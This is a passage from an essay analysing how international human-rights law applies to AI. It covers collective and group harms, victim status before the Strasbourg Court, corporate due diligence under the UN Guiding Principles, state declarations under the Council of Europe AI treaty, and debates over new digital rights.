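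Some harms fall on a group rather than an individual. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, give the example of companies that train AI on the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples without their consent. They also warn that biased algorithms on social media could suppress the views of religious bodies and political parties. A church can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in its own name, but an indigenous people has more difficulty before the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), the Committee held that an individual could not bring a claim about a people's right to self-determination. It did find a violation of Article 27 of the ICCPR, which protects the culture of members of minorities, so a community can sometimes present a collective loss as the loss of each member.

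Discrimination law has a related problem. Software may disadvantage people who share only a pattern in their data, such as shopping at night and moving house often. They don't know they are a group, and "other status" in Article 14 of the European Convention may not cover them. Shany would therefore extend protection beyond the traditional groups. He also accepts that using profiles can be lawful, so a court would still have to separate unfair patterns from reasonable ones.

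The Strasbourg Court has relaxed its rule on victims where it would otherwise have left people without protection. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let an editor challenge a system of secret phone interception without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), it let an association of older women complain about Swiss climate policy, although it held that the four women who applied individually were not victims. A digital-rights group could argue that algorithmic harm, like climate harm, builds up across a population. However, the Court based its reasoning on the special features of climate change and did not allow public-interest cases in general.

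According to *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, most experts think a human right should be individually enforceable, and that anything else is better called a principle. Shany avoids this difficulty by separating prevention from compensation. He proposes requiring states to make developers assess and test systems even if no victim comes forward. That would suit Ana's city better than 54 separate complaints.

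### What companies owe

Since both treaties bind only states, a person harmed by a company's system has to show that the state should have protected her. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law at the time did not let the police compel the internet provider to identify the person who posted it. The Strasbourg Court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life, although no official had done anything to him.

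*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is closer to a dispute about workplace AI. A private employer had read an engineer's messages, including some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the company's account for private purposes. The Court found by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had violated Article 8, because its courts had not properly examined whether he had been warned in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether the employer had good reasons for it. National courts would have to ask much the same questions if an employer used software to analyse its staff's messages. But the judgment was against Romania rather than the employer, and a state has some choice in how it protects people. As Lane found, such cases seldom specify what a company should have done.

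The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call for due diligence and remedies, are meant to fill that gap. According to the Council of Europe, a company should also check whether its preventive measures work and tell people about them. If it cannot deal with every problem at once, it should start with the most severe or irreversible. It must provide a remedy only for harm it causes or contributes to.

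Suppose a software firm sold Ana's city the fraud system and recommended the extra points for certain postcodes. The firm would have contributed to any resulting discrimination, so it should help provide a remedy. If another company only rented computing power to the city, it would be at most linked to the harm through its services. The Guiding Principles don't require that company to compensate anyone, although it may play a part in a wider remedy.

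The Guiding Principles are non-binding, but in 2016 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recommended that states encourage companies to carry out due diligence and, "where appropriate", require it. The principles also influenced a 2024 EU directive on due diligence, though Shany describes efforts to agree on a binding global treaty as futile so far. The Council of Europe's handbook, printed in April 2026, reported that there was still no general guidance on how companies should apply the principles to AI, but that the OECD was preparing some. A firm can therefore follow the principles in good faith and still be unsure whether it must test its software for bias against people with foreign parents.

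The Framework Convention's negotiators compromised instead of imposing uniform duties on companies. Article 3(1)(a) covers public authorities and private actors working for them. Under Article 3(1)(b), a state must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

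By October 2026, three of the signatories to the Council of Europe treaty had made such declarations.

| Signatory | Declaration on private actors | Made on |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply the principles and obligations to their activities | Signature, September 2024 |
| Ukraine | Will take other appropriate measures | Signature, May 2025 |
| EU | Will apply the principles and obligations by implementing the AI Act | Ratification, May 2026 |

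Norway and the EU chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Norway's declaration has no qualification. The EU's makes the same commitment but ties it to the AI Act, which it had already passed. If a private firm ranked job applicants with opaque software, its duties in the EU would come mainly from that Act, and the declaration says only that other EU law "may" contribute. Ukraine did not name any measures, so it could pass a strict law or rely on a voluntary code, as long as the result conforms with the treaty's object and purpose.

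The practical difference may be small for now, since neither Norway nor Ukraine has ratified the treaty. No declaration would let a rejected applicant take the firm to an international court. The choice also does not change a state's older obligations. The Council of Europe notes that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to AI even in areas the new treaty does not cover, and in member states that never join it. A Ukrainian applicant could still argue, as in *Bărbulescu*, that her government had failed to protect her.

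### A complete framework or a limited one

McGregor, Murray and Ng argued in 2019 that international human-rights law already provides a framework for algorithmic accountability, from the design of a system to its use. Su (2022) counts their work among the early comprehensive attempts to apply this law to algorithmic decisions in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*. The material above supports much of their position. Human-rights law assigns duties to states and responsibilities to companies, and requires them to prevent harm as well as repair it. A court applying it can also conclude that an authority should not have used a system at all.

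Su adds three advantages. Human-rights bodies have spent decades working out what contested words mean, whereas a computer scientist has counted at least 21 definitions of fairness. Governments in different regions refer to human rights, which may make it harder for companies to move to wherever the rules are weakest. People can also use institutions that already exist. The first advantage has limits, because Article 14 narrows the choice between definitions but doesn't settle whether Ana's office should equalise error rates or the share of flags that are correct.

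Su's reservations are at least as important. She considers enforcement weak, especially outside Europe and in countries without strong courts. *Glukhin* has since provided a clear European ruling on facial recognition, but the government it was made against had already left the Convention system, so the applicant may never receive his compensation. She also argues that individual claims can distract from larger problems. A privacy case such as *Bridges* can settle whether the police may scan one man's face without addressing the industry that makes such scanning cheap. Su accepts that courts can sometimes go further, and the Strasbourg Court has required states to change institutions as well as compensate applicants.

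Her third warning is about co-optation, in which companies and officials adopt the language and procedures of human rights without changing much. Facebook commissioned a human-rights assessment of its operations in Myanmar after UN investigators concluded that it had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. According to Su, the assessors found that the company had not caused or contributed to any harm, and two other researchers judged that the assessors had not adequately examined the most important effects. Su also mentions a Canadian-owned mine in Eritrea where an auditor had called the risk of child labour remote. Five years later, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by workers who alleged torture there. This example is weaker evidence because the lawsuit was not about child labour.

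The same could happen to Ana. If the welfare office had assessed the impact on her rights and rated it "medium", its lawyers would present the form as evidence that the office had taken care. Su fears that such records can become a ready-made defence against the people a system harms. A court can guard against this by asking what the office changed because of the assessment.

McGregor, Murray and Ng's position on who should act and when is therefore well supported. Their framework is less complete on what people can demand, because it cannot by itself establish a right to a human decision or a clear limit on manipulation. Su's criticisms do not show that another system would do better. Company ethics codes have weaker enforcement, and businesses can even more easily adopt them for appearance's sake.

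### The Munich draft and the objection to new rights

Only a new treaty could close some of the gaps. In July 2024, experts met in Munich to begin drafting a Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights, and more than 50 contributed to it. Kriebitz and Corrigan, who set out the case for it in February 2025, want a binding treaty that would let people opt out of AI systems, understand decisions that affect them and obtain a remedy. States would have to hold multinational companies accountable for harm anywhere in the world, protect the collective rights of indigenous peoples, and prevent abuses in the mines that supply metals for AI hardware. An independent expert would monitor new risks.

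The draft's stated primary aim is "not to establish new rights" but to extend existing protections to AI. That fits the provisions on discrimination and privacy, but is hard to reconcile with a right to opt out, which none of the three instruments contains. The draft's biggest weakness is political, though. The Framework Convention requires much less of governments, yet after two years it has one of the five ratifications it needs.

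Both the Munich draft and Shany's bill face the objection that new rights weaken old ones. One version of the objection is that rights suffer from inflation, so governments will take all of them less seriously if every reasonable demand becomes a human right. The history since 1966 gives this little support. The UN has added treaties on women, children and people with disabilities, and it would be hard to name an older right that courts now apply less strictly because of them. Shany points out that interpretation also causes inflation. If judges put every digital problem under privacy, privacy becomes a "mega-right" with no clear boundaries, and governments may react against the court. The dissenters in *Beeler* raised a similar concern about family life.

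Rights inflation is still a good reason to be selective about new human rights. In 1984, the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed tests for them, which *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* summarises. A new right should have social value, not repeat an existing one, be able to attract wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Shany's rights to privacy protection and freedom from bias largely repeat existing rights, and a general comment could supply most of the missing detail. The right to a human decision meets the tests better, because no article covers it generally and it has support outside the West. An African Union treaty restricts some automated decisions, and Chinese law lets people reject certain ones. The right is weakest on precision, because Shany would accept anything from a human decision-maker to a later appeal.

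The objection has more force where a new right is weaker than a related existing one. Freedom of thought is absolute, while Shany's right against manipulation would have exceptions. He intends it to cover only influence that falls short of control. But a government accused of using AI to control prisoners' thinking would prefer to be judged under the newer, more specific right, and would ask the court to balance its interests against the prisoners'. The drafters would need to state clearly that the absolute protection still applies.

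A tactical version of the objection is that campaigning for a right to an explanation implies that people don't have one yet. Shany recognises this danger and presents his list as an addition to existing rights, which continue to apply. That helps, but the welfare office's lawyers could still quote his paper against Ana while the new bill was a proposal.
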